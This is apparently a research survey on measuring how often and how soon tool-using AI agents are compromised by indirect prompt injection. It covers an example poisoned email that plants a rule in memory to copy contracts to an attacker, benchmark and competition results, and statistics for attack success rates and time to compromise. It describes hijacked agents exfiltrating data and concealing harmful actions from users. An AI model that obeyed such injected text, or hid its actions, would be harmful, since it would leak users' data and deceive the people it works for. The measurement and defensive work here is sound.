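# Measuring the probability and time of compromise in AI agents with tools and memory

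## How an injected instruction takes over an agent, and what can be counted

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A person gives it a goal, such as clearing an inbox or paying a supplier, and the agent works towards it by searching, opening files, sending messages or running code. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in that material, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool, so that the agent follows them. An action the agent then takes is a compromise if it serves the attacker and the user did not authorise it.

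Neither the probability of compromise nor the time to compromise has a settled definition. Published figures for attacks that look similar differ by tens of percentage points, partly because the agents differ and partly because researchers count different events over different periods.

### The agent loop

Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), divides an agent's working cycle into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, update state. The software first assembles a context, all the text the model will read, from the developer's standing rules, the user's request, earlier results and any saved notes. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, a structured request such as a search of the inbox for the word "invoice". The software runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and chooses again,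 until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on agents that manage computer infrastructure, identifies three properties of agents that matter for security. First, tool results go back into the context, so anything a tool returns can influence which tool the agent chooses next. Second, the agent chooses tools and their arguments as it works, so nobody can list its actions in advance. Third, many agents now keep memory between sessions. A session is one conversation or task, and the software clears the context when it ends.

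Agents are vulnerable to injected instructions because the model reads instructions and data in the same context. SQL injection exploits a similar flaw in databases: an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database never interprets the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent. A model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, points out that the same layers of the network process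 all of it, and the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data.

Developers can mark where each piece of text in a prompt came from. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues used prompt techniques that help a model tell its sources apart, and the share of successful attacks on GPT-family models fell from over 50% to below 2%. But the model has to interpret the marks too, so *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that someone without privileges tricks into acting for them.

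Auditors need to estimate a probability of compromise because the flaw has no complete fix. If it had one, they would only need to check that the developer had installed it. Whether an injected instruction succeeds depends on the model's training, the instruction's wording and whatever else is in the context, so the same email may fail against one agent and succeed against another, or fail today and succeed tomorrow.

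### One poisoned email

Our example is an invented assistant that reads its user's email, opens files, sends messages and keeps notes between sessions. Researchers have built very similar test systems. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) simulated an assistant with tools to search the inbox and to send, reply to and forward email, and gave it one of four kinds of memory. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) ran a public hacking contest against a simpler email assistant. The contest used email because attacks of this kind had already appeared in real products, and the paper cites Microsoft's vulnerability notice for one, CVE-2025-32711.

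On a Monday, the attacker sends the assistant's user an email that looks like a supplier's notice. One line is an instruction to send copies of all future contracts to an outside address, supposedly for an audit.

*Exposure* happens when the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and the search tool brings the email into the context. The assistant needs permission to read the inbox, but anyone, including the attacker, can send email to it. If the search does not return the attacker's email, there is no exposure. On the harder levels of the contest, the model saw that email only if it ranked among the ten most relevant to the user's question.

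In the next step, *adoption*, the model takes the line about contracts as part of its own task, when it should have treated it as something to mention in the summary. No permission setting directly governs this step, because it happens inside the model. An observer can only infer it from what the model writes or does next.

*Storage* follows when the assistant writes itself a note to always copy contracts to the audit address. To do this, it needs permission to write to memory in a session where it has read a stranger's text. A developer can withhold that permission, and Das and colleagues test a defence that does this.

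Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send a signed contract to a client. The assistant loads its notes, finds the rule, opens the contract, and sends one copy to the client and another to the attacker. Sending the attacker a copy is the *harmful action*. It requires permission to load old notes into a new context, to open the file, and to send a message to an address the user never approved.

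Not all attacks follow this route. The email could have asked for a contract immediately, which would have skipped the storage stage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which arranges known incidents by date, counts two or three stages in attacks from 2023 and up to five in later ones. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that models that refused a malicious instruction sometimes still saved it to memory, where a later session or a weaker model could act on it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-stage scheme that runs from planting the text to detection and recovery, and stresses that planting and activation can happen far apart in time and in different components.

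### Which event counts as the compromise

Studies have counted an agent as compromised at almost every stage of this process. *Zombie Agents* (2026) counts an infection as successful once the agent saves the attacker's text to long-term storage. In the *INFUSE* benchmark (2026), the language model that scores each run can mark the agent as compromised because the agent's reasoning has adopted the attacker's goal. Das and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the agent sends the attacker an email containing all the personal data in the user's message. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) hides one malicious email among harmless ones and gives separate scores for entry into memory, for how far the agent's reply reveals the attack, and for the effect on later behaviour.

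Adoption alone is not compromise if compromise means an unauthorised action that serves the attacker. Storage is harder to classify, because writing the note is arguably already such an action. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats storage as an intermediate outcome, and its results show most clearly how much that choice matters. The benchmark has 310 cases in which malicious content reaches an agent during an ordinary task and a normal request follows in a later session. It runs every case on 24 configurations of agent software, memory system and language model, and checks each run at several points.

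| Event | Share of all cases, averaged over configurations |
|---|---|
| The memory accepts a write | 91.1% |
| The malicious meaning persists in memory | 84.2% |
| The agent recalls it in the later task | 76.1% |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% |
| The whole chain ends in the specified harm | 50.3% |

The same set of runs can therefore be reported as a rate of 91% or 50%, depending on which checkpoint is counted. The largest drop is between recall and adoption. These rates are only descriptive because each configuration ran each case once. A language model judged most of the checkpoints. It agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of labels, so the small gap between the last two rows is uncertain.

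The choice of denominator can change a reported rate as much as the choice of event to count. Chen and colleagues report that 59.6% of the cases in which they had already found poisoned memory went on to the specified harm. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents followed injected rules in 59.38% to 76.39% of runs, depending on the agent and model. It counts only runs in which the agent had retained the rule, and warns that these are not rates for all cases. A hypothetical agent that retained 10% of injected rules and followed 75% of those would score 75% by this method, but its rate over all cases would be 7.5%.

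Wang and colleagues also ran a side experiment with instructions hidden in a web page's image. The agent retained the instruction in 52.5% of runs and acted on it in a later session in 40%. In six of the runs where it acted on the instruction later, the memory check had found nothing, so either the check missed something or the instruction influenced the agent in some other way.

The gap was even wider in the email contest. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defence undetected and trigger the right tool call with the right arguments. Participants produced 208,095 unique prompts. About 29,000 of them triggered the tool, which is the relevant count for the model alone. Only about 3,000 also evaded the defences, which is the relevant count for the whole system.

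None of these figures includes the probability that malicious content reaches the agent. Chen and colleagues assume that it gets into the agent's workflow, and do not model how often. Two users could have the same agent, with the same test score, and face very different risks if one receives a poisoned email every hour and the other receives one in a decade.

### Five clocks

A probability of compromise also needs something to accumulate over. "A 2% chance" could mean per email or per year.

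*Attempts* are the natural unit of time when an attacker can try again, and the easiest to count in a laboratory. They suit comparisons between defences because they measure how many tries each one withstands before it fails. A *turn* is one pass through the agent loop or one exchange with the user. Counting turns shows when in a session the compromise happened. Developers need this count to estimate how long an agent can safely run before a person checks its work.

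The delay before a dormant instruction takes effect should be counted in *sessions*. Das and colleagues poison their assistant once, then let up to 100 harmless sessions pass before the user mentions something worth stealing, so a count of attempts would stay at one throughout. *Calendar days* matter to the operator, who has to decide when to clean out the memory or retire a model. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a poisoned supplier document on 30 May and misroutes a payment on 13 July, 44 days after a single attempt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by such time scales, including a single call to the model, a session, and a series of sessions.

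*Attacker hours* measure the effort an attack takes, which affects whether a target is worth attacking. They are the hardest to record because much of the work may happen out of the victim's sight. Das and colleagues write their emails with a search program that proposes eight variants a round for up to 40 rounds, so the first email a victim sees may come after about 320 others, all tested on a copy of the assistant.

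No fixed rate converts one clock into another. The main phase of the email contest drew 370,724 submissions in eight weeks, roughly 6,500 a day, while an ordinary office assistant might receive one malicious email in a month or none. Time to compromise also depends on whether the clock starts at deployment, at first exposure or when the injected instruction is stored, and results with different starting points cannot be compared.

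### Time to compromise as a random variable

Once the event, the clock and the starting point are fixed, the time to compromise is a random variable, *T*: the number of the attempt (or turn, or session) at which the first compromise happens. Two functions describe it. The survival function is the probability that no compromise has happened by time *t*:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the probability of compromise at the next step, given none so far:

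h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

To survive *t* steps an agent has to survive each one in turn, so the hazards determine the survival function:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If *T* is the time of an agent's first compromise and S(t) is the probability that *T* is later than *t*, then the probability of at least one compromise by time *t* is 1 − S(t). *T* can be infinite, for example when a stored instruction takes effect only if the user raises a certain topic and the user never does. If there is some chance that the agent is never compromised, S(t) levels off above zero and the mean time to compromise is infinite, even if compromise happens quickly in all other cases.

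A test usually ends before every agent has failed. For the remaining agents, it gives only a lower bound on the time to failure, and statisticians call these observations censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which is not a security study, applies the standard treatment of censoring to language-model agents. It follows each agent for at most 20 steps, records the step at which the agent first makes a certain move that ends the episode, and treats agents that never make that move as censored at step 20. It computes survival curves with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which at each step divides the number of failures by the number of agents still under observation.

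In an invented test, ten copies of the email assistant are due to face 20 attempts each. Two are compromised at attempt 5, and the testers stop four uncompromised copies after attempt 10 because the budget runs short. Of the other four, one is compromised at attempt 15 and three last to the end. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival through 20 attempts is 8/10 × 3/4 = 0.6, which makes the estimated chance of compromise 40%. Dividing the three failures by the ten copies would give 30%, but that counts the four stopped copies as survivors of attempts 11 to 20, which they never faced. Averaging the three observed failure times would be more misleading, because it gives about 8 attempts for an agent that is more likely than not to survive 20. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the testers' reason for stopping had nothing to do with how close a copy was to failing.

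In the simplest model, every attempt has the same hazard. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success (another invented figure), whatever happened before. Then S(t) = 0.98^t, and the mean time to compromise is 1/0.02 = 50 attempts. The chance of compromise passes one half earlier, at attempt 35, where it reaches 50.7%, and it is about 64% by attempt 50. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of agents last much longer, with about 13% still uncompromised after 100 attempts. If a test stopped at 20 attempts, about two thirds of its runs would end without a compromise.

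How long thirty-five attempts take depends on how often they arrive. An assistant that receives one malicious email each working day would take seven weeks to receive thirty-five. At the rate of the email contest, it would take about eight minutes if every submission went to a single target.

There are four competing views on which of these quantities deserves attention. The first treats compromise as a success rate per attempt, called the attack success rate (ASR), which testers estimate by running many attacks and counting how many succeed. The second measures the effort, in attempts, hours or money, that an attacker needs before an attack works. The third treats compromise as a path through tools, memory and permissions, so the task is to find which routes a given system leaves open and how likely an attacker is to complete them. The fourth is that no probability, however low, can assure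 security against an opponent who chooses the next attack after seeing how the earlier ones failed.

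## The view that compromise is a success rate per attempt

The ASR is a simple fraction:

ASR = attacks that succeed / attacks tried

The case for measuring compromise as a success rate per attempt is practical. If two agents face the same attacks during the same tasks, and one fixed rule determines whether the attack succeeded in each run, any difference between their rates comes from the agents or from chance. Anyone can repeat the test when a new model appears.

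Developers need this kind of comparison to choose between defences. *INFUSE* tested several defences against the same 20 attacks, on tasks where agents had proved especially vulnerable. Explicit warnings against injected instructions cut the mean ASR of five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. The ready-made safety classifiers Qwen Guard and Llama Guard only cut it to about 44%. Paraphrasing the untrusted text helped on average but made two of the five models easier to attack, which would have been hard to predict without a test.

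### How AgentDojo checks for success

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a typical test set of this kind. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), it simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and a team chat, with tools that change the simulated data. It combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 ways. In one combination, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the calendar entry contains an attacker's hidden instruction to email a set message to a particular address.

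When the run ends, a short program inspects the simulated environment, and the attack counts as successful if the agent sent the email. The check doesn't depend on what the agent writes, so an agent that claims to have sent the email without calling the tool does not count as compromised. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a user request to test whether it can do the task at all, because an agent that fails for lack of ability would otherwise look secure.

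The resulting rate still depends heavily on how the attacks were generated. Hofer and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with two automated methods on 80 task combinations. One method, in which a language model writes and revises the injected text, reached an ASR of 45.2%. The other, which uses the target model's gradients to swap individual tokens, reached 24.1%. An ASR therefore describes an agent together with a set of attacks, not the agent alone.

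### The 2026 public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition for human attackers, which the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, most of them leading models of 2025, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with ASRs from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

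The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The main results exclude four pilot scenarios. In each scenario, a user had already given the agent an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent had just read. In one, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant wrote part of a marketing email. The aim was to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

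An attack normally had to pass two checks. A program looked for the harmful action among the agent's tool calls, file changes or clicks. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One was always concealment, which required that the reply not reveal the injection or the harmful action. The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model.

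The concealment requirement makes this criterion narrower than defining compromise as an unauthorised action that serves the attacker. An agent that sends a contract to a stranger and then tells its user has been compromised, but the competition would usually have scored the attack as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed that check, so its published 0.5% implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is therefore 17 times Claude's when concealment is required, but only about eight times when it is not.

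Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection, the exact action they had to trigger, and which tools the agent had used, though not the tools' full definitions. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their usual attack filters. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. This is fair with respect to the attackers' knowledge, but an ASR averages over everyone's attempts, including beginners' first drafts, and a skilled attacker could do much better than the average against the same model.

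### One model, several rates

The competition data give at least three defensible success rates for each model.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% | 100% |
| Share of 2,679 previously successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

The first row is the ASR that Dziemian and colleagues report. The second comes from the same attempts, but its denominator is the 37 scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or more than 300 per scenario, so this row partly reflects how many times they tried. ASR@k, the share of test cases in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, fixes the number of tries. The rates in the third row are much higher because they come from rerunning, on every model, attacks that had already worked on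 at least one of the 13. The order of the models also changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse on the rerun.

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict. Dividing the successes by the 67,634 verdicts they asked for gives 12.8%, four times the rate per attack tried.

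Dividing all 8,648 successes by all attempts gives 3.2%. This pooled figure is an average of the success rates on each model, weighted by how many attempts participants made on each, so it does not estimate how often any particular model fails. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000, and the pooled rate for those two is about 5.5%. If their attempt counts had been swapped, with the same success rate on each model, the pooled rate for the two would have been about 3.5%.

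INFUSE avoids this problem by giving each of its 19 models equal weight in the average, but a model with 94 runs then counts as much as one with 1,977. The success rate also depends on which runs are included in the denominator. INFUSE's 40 tasks and 56 attacks make 2,240 combinations, but the researchers ran an attack only where the task offered a suitable place to hide it. Of the 1,599 attacks run on GPT-5, 26.3% succeeded. If the other 641 combinations counted as failed attacks, the rate would be 18.8%.

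Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the software around the model. INFUSE took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple test harness, where the agent can only issue shell commands, and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The model, task and attack stayed the same, but only 102 of the attacks (22.4%) worked again. Part of that drop is unrelated to the software, because the attacks were selected for having succeeded once, and some would have failed on a second try anywhere. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model.

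### Government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses success rates to compare models from different countries. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covers three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. CAISI found that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

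Although a ratio of 12 between success rates is strong evidence about which models were easier to hijack in that test, it is weak evidence about how dangerous any of them is to use, because 6% and 0.5% give the same ratio as 96% and 8%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of another Chinese model, explains the method in more detail. CAISI places attacks with four malicious goals in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. It starts with 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, goal and type of document, it picks the attack that works best on a development set, then measures that attack's success rate on separate test cases. The best of the 31 attacks probably did well on the development set partly by chance, so measuring it on the same cases would overstate its success rate.

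The check in this test records whether the agent completed the malicious task partially or fully. An ASR can change considerably depending on whether partial completion counts. In a hypothetical test of 100 runs, an agent tries to send a stolen file in 20, and the mail tool blocks 15 of those messages because the address is not on an approved list. Counting attempted actions gives an ASR of 20%, and counting only completed ones gives 5%. The higher figure measures how often the model follows the attacker's instructions, which a developer needs to know before connecting it to a different mail tool. The lower figure measures how often the attack succeeds against the whole system as it stands, and it would rise if somebody removed the list.

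### Programs and language models as judges

INFUSE scored its runs in both usual ways. A program searched for concrete traces of the attack, such as a stolen file, a changed credential or a code change that the attacker wanted. A language model judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of each run and marked the run as compromised if the injected text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, but not if the agent had only noticed, quoted or reasoned about the text. Averaged over the 19 models, the ASR was 15.4% when scored by the program and 19.6% when scored by the judge.

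The two methods' results were only four points apart, but they gave different verdicts on 10.8% of individual runs. In about three quarters of these, only the judge found a compromise. The researchers read 50 of the disagreements and found that the usual reason was partial compliance, where the agent started to follow the instruction but never produced the result the program checked for. Where only the program found a compromise, the agent had usually done something for the user's own task, such as a web request, that happened to match the program's pattern.

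The choice of method can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 is more robust than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo by the judge's verdicts (12.6% against 16.8%) but far less robust by the program's (19.6% against 7.5%). A plausible explanation is that a more capable agent more often finishes the tasks it starts, including the attacker's. But a more active agent will also match the program's patterns by accident more often, so the program's figures are not conclusive either.

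To see how often the judge was wrong, three people labelled 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs they marked as compromised and gave a different verdict on 9 of the 117 they marked as unaffected. The sample deliberately included many runs on which language models gave conflicting verdicts, so the judge's error rate over the whole benchmark is probably lower. On the same sample, a majority vote of three models from different companies caught 95% of the compromises, and 93% of the runs it flagged were real compromises.

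Judge errors do the most damage when the true rate is low:

reported rate = (true rate × share of compromises caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of clean runs wrongly flagged)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of compromises and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. If the true compromise rate is 30%, the judge flags 28.4% of runs, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 0.5%, it flags 2.4%, nearly five times too many, and about four in five of the flagged runs are false alarms. Testers who know both error rates can calculate the true rate, but they need to know the share of clean runs wrongly flagged very precisely. If that share were 2.4% instead of 2%, the corrected estimate in the second case would fall almost to zero.

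The competition had some protection against this problem. In most scenarios, a program also had to detect the harmful action, so a mistaken verdict on the agent's reply could not make a failed attack count as a success. This makes the competition's lowest rates more believable than if a language model had been the only judge.

### How certain a rate is

Dziemian and colleagues give an ASR of 4.82% for the tool-use scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The attempts were not independent, though the interval is about as narrow as one would expect if all 90,000 had been. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A single participant produced 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and 9 models, using one template that persuades the agent it is inside a simulation. Each scenario also received thousands of attempts, and some scenarios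 are easier to attack than others.

Related attempts carry less information than independent ones. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts on the same scenario. With 5,000 attempts per scenario and an invented correlation of just 0.01, the divisor is about 51. The 90,000 attempts are then worth fewer than 1,800 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 3.8% to 5.8%.

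Testers can avoid estimating *ρ* by resampling whole scenarios. They draw scenarios at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and recalculate the ASR. They repeat this thousands of times and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This interval reflects how much the rate might have changed if the organisers had thought of different scenarios. Resampling whole participants shows how much it might have changed with different attackers.

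CAISI reports that none of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but an observed rate of 0% does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the largest *p* that would produce this result at least 5% of the time, and it is close to 3/n. A test with no successes in 129 independent cases is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3%. To show that a model is at least as robust as Claude Opus 4.5, which had an ASR of 0.5% in the competition, testers would need about 600 independent cases with no successes.

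The cases also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. CAISI's four malicious goals and three types of document make at most twelve combinations, and every test case within a combination uses the same attack. If all the cases within a combination always had the same outcome, *n* would be 12 however many cases CAISI ran, and the upper bound would be about 22%. The dependence is probably much weaker than that, but zero successes from a few attacks repeated many times is still weaker evidence than zero successes from the same number of attempts that each use a different attack. GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds of attacks designed specifically for it than the American closed models did.

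### A rate without a clock

An ASR has no unit of time. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that their rates do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world, and they note that even a low rate matters for agents that process thousands of outside documents a day. An operator who wants a risk per month also needs to know how often attacks reach the agent and how good those attacks are.

Another weakness of a rate per run is that runs differ in length. INFUSE reports that models which took more steps on ordinary tasks also tended to have a higher ASR (a correlation of about 0.5), but among runs of the same model the correlation was about zero. The paper does not claim that length causes compromise. A single yes or no per run cannot show whether longer runs give an injection more chances to work, because it does not record when the agent read the injected text or how many steps later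 it obeyed.

Runs that stop early are a clearer problem, because an ASR counts them as failed attacks even though they are censored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest ASR in INFUSE by the judge's verdicts, at 3.2%, but many of its runs hit a spending limit before they finished, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as robustness.

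## The view that compromise is measured by the attacker's effort

An attacker whose email fails today can usually send another tomorrow. An attacker who expects to succeed eventually cares less about the success rate of a single email than about the total effort required, which might be ten attempts or ten thousand. On this view, compromise should be measured by how much effort an attacker needs before an attack works.

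The argument is economic. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $2 and succeeds 1% of the time. A success then costs $200 on average, so an agent is worth attacking if it can pay out $5,000 but not if it can pay out only $50. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% raises the average cost to $2,000. This should deter attackers who count their costs and are after less than $2,000, but it won't deter one who is after $5,000.

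Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) object in *Helpful to a Fault* that a plain success rate ignores the time, computing power and money an attack takes, although attackers and defenders have limited amounts of all three.

### ASR@k and attempts to first success

The simplest way to bring effort into a success rate is to allow more than one try, as ASR@k does by counting a case as broken if any of *k* attempts succeeds. Testers could make exactly *k* attempts on every case, but they get a steadier estimate by making more. If *c* out of *n* attempts on a case succeeded, the estimated chance that *k* attempts would include a success is

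1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is about 19%. Testers then average these estimates over all the cases.

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, use this estimator, which programmers know as pass@k. In their tests, an attacking model without tools talks to an agent that has them and tries to talk it into a forbidden tool call. This is not indirect injection, because the attacker speaks to the agent directly, but the measures carry over. They made 100 attempts on each of 41 tasks. An attacking model that had only been told to be adversarial had an ASR of 1.7% and an ASR@10 of 15.0%, so an agent that looked nearly secure against one attempt failed on about one task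 in seven within ten. After the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, the figures were 67.0% and 80.4%. (Extending such figures to a larger *k* depends on whether repeated attempts behave like independent draws.)

The other basic measure is the time to compromise, *T*, counted in attempts. ASR@k is the probability that *T* is at most *k*, so plotting it for every *k* gives the distribution of *T* up to the largest *k* tested.

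### STING: a budget of strategies and turns

Talokar and colleagues built STING, an automated test that measures how much persistence a malicious user needs before an agent helps with a harmful task. A planning model breaks the task into phases and creates an innocent-looking persona, and an attacking model then works through the phases in conversation with the agent. After each reply, one judge checks whether the agent refused. If it did not, another judge checks whether it completed the current phase. The attacking model then tries again or moves on to the next phase.

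One such plan is a strategy. It succeeds if the agent completes every phase within ten turns. If it fails, STING tries the next strategy, up to a limit of ten, and it stops at the first success. The random variable is the number of the first successful strategy, *K*, which is infinite if none succeeds. The discovery function is the probability of a success by strategy *s*:

D(s) = P(K ≤ s) = 1 − S(s)

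The 44 harmful tasks came from the public test set of the AgentHarm benchmark. Each has four wordings, which makes 176 prompts. Talokar and colleagues estimate the discovery curve with the Kaplan–Meier method and treat prompts still unbroken after all ten strategies as censored. Because STING follows every unbroken case to the tenth strategy, the estimate at each point is the share of prompts broken so far. Kaplan–Meier would make a difference only if the testers had abandoned some cases earlier. The reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow, since the four wordings of a task are not independent cases.

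The table gives the results in English. The AgentHarm score gives partial credit for each required step the agent carries out. For STING, it is the best score any strategy reached.

| Target | Prompts broken within ten strategies | Score, single request | Score, five strategies | Score, ten strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
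| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

On a single request, Gemini 3 Flash was the most helpful to a criminal. After five strategies it ranked third, because persistence barely raised its score but nearly doubled the scores of Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model reached most of its final score early, and the last five strategies added only three to five points.

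These results also depend on the quality of the attacker. Replacing the planning model with a weaker one lowered the average score against Qwen3-Next from 69.7 to 58.8, while weakening the attacking model and the judges made little difference. A count such as "ten strategies" therefore measures the attacker's effort only for a particular planner.

Judge errors also matter more here than in a plain success rate, because the test stops at the first success. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of failed strategies, about 10% of secure cases would count as broken after ten strategies. STING's judge seems to make fewer such errors, since human annotators agreed with 99% of its verdicts that a phase was complete, and a false success would usually require more than one wrong verdict.

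### One number for the whole curve

Two agents can have the same success rate at the end of a test and very different curves. Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve with a measure they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD). A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. RMJD is the sum of the discovery function over the budget:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

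In a hypothetical example, attackers break each of two agents in half of all cases by the tenth strategy. The first agent breaks at strategy 1 or not at all, so its D(s) is 0.5 throughout and its RMJD is 5.0. The second breaks at strategy 10 or not at all, so its D(s) is zero until then and its RMJD is 0.5. Both have an ASR@10 of 50%, but an attacker who can try only three strategies will break the first agent half the time and never break the second.

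With a budget of ten strategies, a case scores 11 − *K* if the attacker first succeeds on strategy *K*, and zero if the attacker never succeeds. RMJD is the average score, so it combines how often an agent fails with how soon. An agent that fails on the first strategy in 10% of cases and never in the rest has an RMJD of 1.0, and so does an agent that always fails, but only on the tenth strategy. Most operators would much prefer the first agent. RMJD also grows with the budget, so a value from a ten-strategy test cannot be compared with one from a twenty-strategy test.

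In the STING results, RMJD ranked the five models in the same order as the table. That order held at every number of strategies, so RMJD did not change the conclusion about which model was weakest. RMJD would be more useful where the models' curves cross.

### Comparing hazards

Talokar and colleagues also wanted to know whether attacks work sooner in some languages than in others. They used a Cox model, a standard tool of medical statistics, in which each harmful task has its own baseline hazard and the language multiplies it:

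hazard at strategy s = baseline hazard of the task at s × exp(β)

The factor exp(β) is the hazard ratio, with English as the reference. If a strategy in English has a 5% chance of being the first to succeed, a hazard ratio of 2 means the same strategy in the other language has about a 10% chance. The baseline hazard can have any shape. At each strategy number, the model compares how often each language succeeds, using only runs of the same task that are still unbroken. Comparing runs only within the same task is called stratification, and it keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the comparison.

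These are the 95% confidence intervals for the hazard ratios:

| Language of attack | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

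Five of the eighteen intervals exclude 1, where chance alone would produce about one. The clearest case is Telugu on Qwen3-Next, where the hazard ratio shows a larger difference than the success rates do. Within ten strategies, attackers broke 80% of prompts in Telugu and 85% in English, but the hazard was 26% to 56% lower in Telugu, so attackers needed more strategies to reach nearly the same success rate. Each strategy also used more tokens, because the same message took about five times as many in Telugu.

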